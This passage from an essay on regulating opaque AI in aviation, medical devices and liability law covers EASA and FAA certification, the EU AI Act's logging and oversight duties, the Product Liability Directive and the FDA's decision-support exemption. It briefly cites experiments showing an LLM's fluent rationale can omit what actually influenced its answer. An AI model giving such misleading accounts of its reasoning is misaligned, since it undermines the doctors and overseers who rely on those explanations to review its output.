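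Worden argues that testing can't justify trust in large networks where failure would be catastrophic. Regulators haven't rejected this argument, but they haven't yet agreed on any evidence that would answer it.

The FAA complains instead that the draft joint standard concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished product. It wants measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This is fair, because a company can follow a careful process and still produce a bad model. But tests of the finished model can't expose a condition missing from both the training and the test data, whereas someone reviewing how the company chose its data might notice it.

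The FAA has tried its approach on a low-risk case. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins described the network, its domain, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. Because a pilot can ignore a bad suggestion, the software needed to meet only level D, which covers software whose failure would have minor effects. The case shows that a network nobody can read has a route to approval, at least for low-risk uses.

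### Explanations for pilots and for investigators

EASA distinguishes the explanation a pilot needs from the one an engineer or investigator needs. If the runway camera stops giving guidance because low cloud is hiding the runway, the pilot needs to know that at once. A map of the network's activity would be useless to the pilot. After a crash, investigators need the recorded images, the exact version of the model and whatever technical analysis is possible. EASA's 2024 guidance therefore covers recording data for both accident investigations and routine monitoring.

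The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical functions if nobody can understand or track how they process their inputs. EASA is more permissive. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it requires developers who can't fully explain a model's internal logic to add other safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The pilots' stricter rule would be easier to enforce, but it would exclude most camera systems, including some that might detect a runway better than a tired crew.

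The June draft partly accepts the argument from performance. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure could be catastrophic. This resembles London's argument about drugs, except that EASA would exclude the cases where the statistics are weakest.

It is less clear who would answer for a system that acts without human supervision. In its conference paper, EASA lists "who remains responsible" as a question for authorities to ask about advanced automation, but doesn't answer it. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that the rules must also define what authority such machines have, because certifying them isn't enough.

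### Why expert systems count as AI

EASA's June draft also covers systems with written knowledge. Waller's presentation for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists expert systems and inference engines among the techniques that require guidance. According to the essay on the June draft, EASA distinguishes these systems from traditional programs, in which people write every rule into the code and can trace it. In a knowledge-based system, a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from the rules, so developers have to show that the knowledge is correct and complete.

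No expert had written a rule that a patient who isn't a compromised host has received no steroids, but MYCIN reached that conclusion by joining two other rules.

This is a practical concern because, as EASA noted in 2024, strict safety standards were pushing some companies back towards knowledge-based AI. Any that expected to avoid new assurance work by choosing written rules would still face it under the June draft.

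EASA took its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI in general. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons" but includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gave early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI.

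MYCIN would therefore count as AI. The rule in Tandem's pump probably would not, because people chose its thresholds and its only statistical step is fitting a straight line to recent readings. Systems in between are harder to classify. For example, a programmer could rewrite a small rule base as a long series of ordinary if-statements that gave the same advice in every case. The original might count as AI and the copy might not, although the difference would not matter to a patient.

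A stronger criticism is that the definition excludes some of the most harmful software described earlier. MCAS and the Robodebt formula both executed rules that people had written, so neither would have been AI under the Act. The usual reply, which is correct, is that aircraft certification law already covers programs like MCAS and administrative law covers those like Robodebt. But those laws applied at the time and did not prevent the harm. The reply therefore supports enforcing the older laws more than it shows that written rules are safe.

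### Logs, documents and human oversight

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that protects safety in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as running critical infrastructure. (For aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the details to aviation law, and EASA wrote its November proposal in response.)

Developers must design a high-risk system to record events automatically while it operates. They must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. It must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, the training data and the test results. The developers of a controller like Fox's would have to explain why they chose its risk score and its penalty of 100,000 points. A court could read that explanation without understanding the policy, so the documentation meets much of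 Kroll's demand that people account for their choices.

The system must also allow a person to supervise it. That person must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must know that people tend to trust machines too much. The organisation using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary training and authority.

Elish's work suggests that a legally required supervisor could easily become a moral crumple zone. An employee who checks 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, but the company can still point to the employee's signature after an accident. Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires real competence and authority, and that a supervisor without enough time isn't exercising effective oversight. EASA's conference paper likewise warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Whether the Act's requirement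 protects the employee will depend on whether authorities look at working conditions as well as job descriptions.

The retention period for logs is a plainer weakness. Companies must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, but the Act's fixed minimum is only six months. Six months would have been enough for Claude's false tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days. But a patient harmed gradually by poor insulin doses might not suspect the pump for years, and the logs may have been deleted by then.

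The EU has also postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were late and companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what counted as compliance. That reason is fair as far as it goes, but the delay also means that people can sue over defective AI in Europe before most developers of high-risk AI have a duty under the Act to keep the evidence.

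### What an injured person has to prove

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, but the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them.

A patient suing the maker of a pump with a learned policy could hardly prove this without help. Under the directive, if the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over the policy's weights might not be enough. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. Under this rule, Tesla would have taken a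 larger risk by failing to produce the Benavides crash data.

The directive also covers cases in which disclosure doesn't settle the matter. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if:

- the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and
- the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The directive's introduction gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. According to the introduction, claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The manufacturer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

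Suppose a pump's learned policy kept delivering insulin while a patient's glucose fell from 110 to 45. The patient's expert reruns the disclosed version with the recorded readings and finds that it delivers insulin in 70 of 100 similar cases where doctors would stop it. Although the expert can't explain why, these results would probably be enough to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer would then have to show that the pump was safe or that something else caused the injury.

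Complexity alone doesn't create the presumption, because the claimant must also show that a defect or causal link is likely. This answers manufacturers' objection that they may have to pay for injuries their products didn't cause, simply because the products are complicated. Manufacturers are also in the best position to reduce the uncertainty, by keeping good logs or choosing a model that they can explain. If Tandem's rule had caused the injury, the patient's expert could have demonstrated the fault directly, so the presumption would have mattered less. The directive therefore makes a company that chooses an opaque system bear some of the cost of that opacity, much as Bryson proposed.

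Claimants' lawyers, by contrast, worry that an injured person still needs an expert to make the claim plausible, and that courts in different countries may disagree about what "likely" means. Some faults may also be too subtle to show up in one patient's records.

Manufacturers also have a defence that brings back a version of the responsibility gap. Unless a member state has removed it, they can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A company should usually fail if it argues that no known method could have revealed a strange response hidden in billions of weights, because running the model on the readings that later triggered the response would have revealed it. A judge might be more willing to accept the argument if finding those readings in advance would have taken billions of tests.

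The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as a wrongful debt. The Commission proposed a separate law to help people sue over harm from AI in cases where they must prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Whether a doctor can review the recommendation

American law gives some medical software an exemption that depends partly on whether people can follow its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

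- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as glucose sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

An insulin pump can't use this exemption, and neither can a chatbot that gives a parent treatment advice, because a parent isn't a health professional. A program that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor might qualify. In its guidance on the test, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends giving the doctor a plain-language account of the program's logic, the data behind it, the results of clinical validation and any important information missing from the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions doesn't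 meet the test, because the doctor wouldn't have time to review this information. That would probably exclude the AI Clinician, since sepsis can kill within hours.

The FDA relaxed its approach in the 2026 revision. Under the 2022 version, a program usually had to offer a list of options to qualify. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that recommends only one option, if only one is medically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Developers had complained that doctors gained nothing from a list padded with bad options.

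The exemption gives companies a reason to make software reviewable, because they can then sell it without FDA review. But an LLM can attach a fluent rationale and a list of guidelines to any recommendation, and the experiments with planted hints show that the rationale may leave out what influenced the answer.

Supporters of the test can reply that a doctor needs good reasons for a treatment, whatever calculation produced the suggestion. If a program recommends penicillin and cites a guideline, the doctor can read the guideline, just as anyone can check Claude's sum by carrying the 1, however Claude computed it.

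This reply is convincing when the reasons on the screen are enough to settle the question, but much weaker for predictions. Suppose a program labels a pneumonia patient "low risk" and lists a normal temperature and stable blood pressure as its reasons. If asthma lowered the score, as it probably did in Caruana's network, but isn't listed, the doctor has nothing to object to. Requiring companies to show that the listed reasons affected the output, by changing them and rerunning the program, would solve much of this problem.

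### Approving changes in advance

Frozen models are easier to certify, but their mistakes go uncorrected. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and the risks they pose. If a later update follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

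A pump maker might plan to retrain its glucose forecaster every year on data from new patients and promise to release the retrained version only if its forecasts stay within set limits for both children and adults. The EU's AI Act similarly doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the developer planned and documented at the first one.

A manufacturer could keep retraining until a version passed by chance. Suppose the test has 300 cases and allows no failures. A version that really fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰). If the company trains 20 such versions and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The plan can guard against this by requiring a record of every failed attempt and a second test, on fresh cases, of the version that passed. Patients then get corrections sooner, and an investigator can see how each version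 qualified for release.

### When the responsible company doesn't have the evidence

Most of these rules put duties on the company that sells the finished product, or on the hospital or airline that uses it. But that organisation may have bought the model from someone else. A pump maker that sends patients' data to an outside company's LLM can log what it sent and what came back, though it may not have the weights, the training data or any control over when the model changes.

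The AI Act partly recognises this. Companies must keep a high-risk system's logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and they could control very few of them. A supplier whose model forms part of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's developer the information and technical access needed to comply. Small buyers have limited power to check whether what they receive is complete, particularly if the supplier treats its test results as trade secrets.

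Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured patient can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the pump. The disclosure rules cover evidence that a defendant has at its disposal, so if the patient sued only the pump maker, the LLM company's internal tests might never be disclosed. The pump maker could also be liable for a fault it had no means of finding.

The pump maker can best protect itself by demanding, before it signs the contract, a fixed model version, full logs and the right to rerun old versions. Strict liability gives it a strong reason to insist. If the supplier refuses, the pump maker can run an open-weight model on its own servers. It would then control the version and the records, but it still wouldn't know everything about how the model was trained.

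Regulators can face the same difficulty. EASA suggests that other authorities ask, among other things, what they can review directly and what they may need someone independent to assess. The June draft would allow off-the-shelf models such as LLMs into aviation only under strict limits on how critical their function is, according to the essay on its opening chapters. An airline's troubleshooting assistant might qualify, since an engineer can check its suggestion against the maintenance manual before working on the aircraft.
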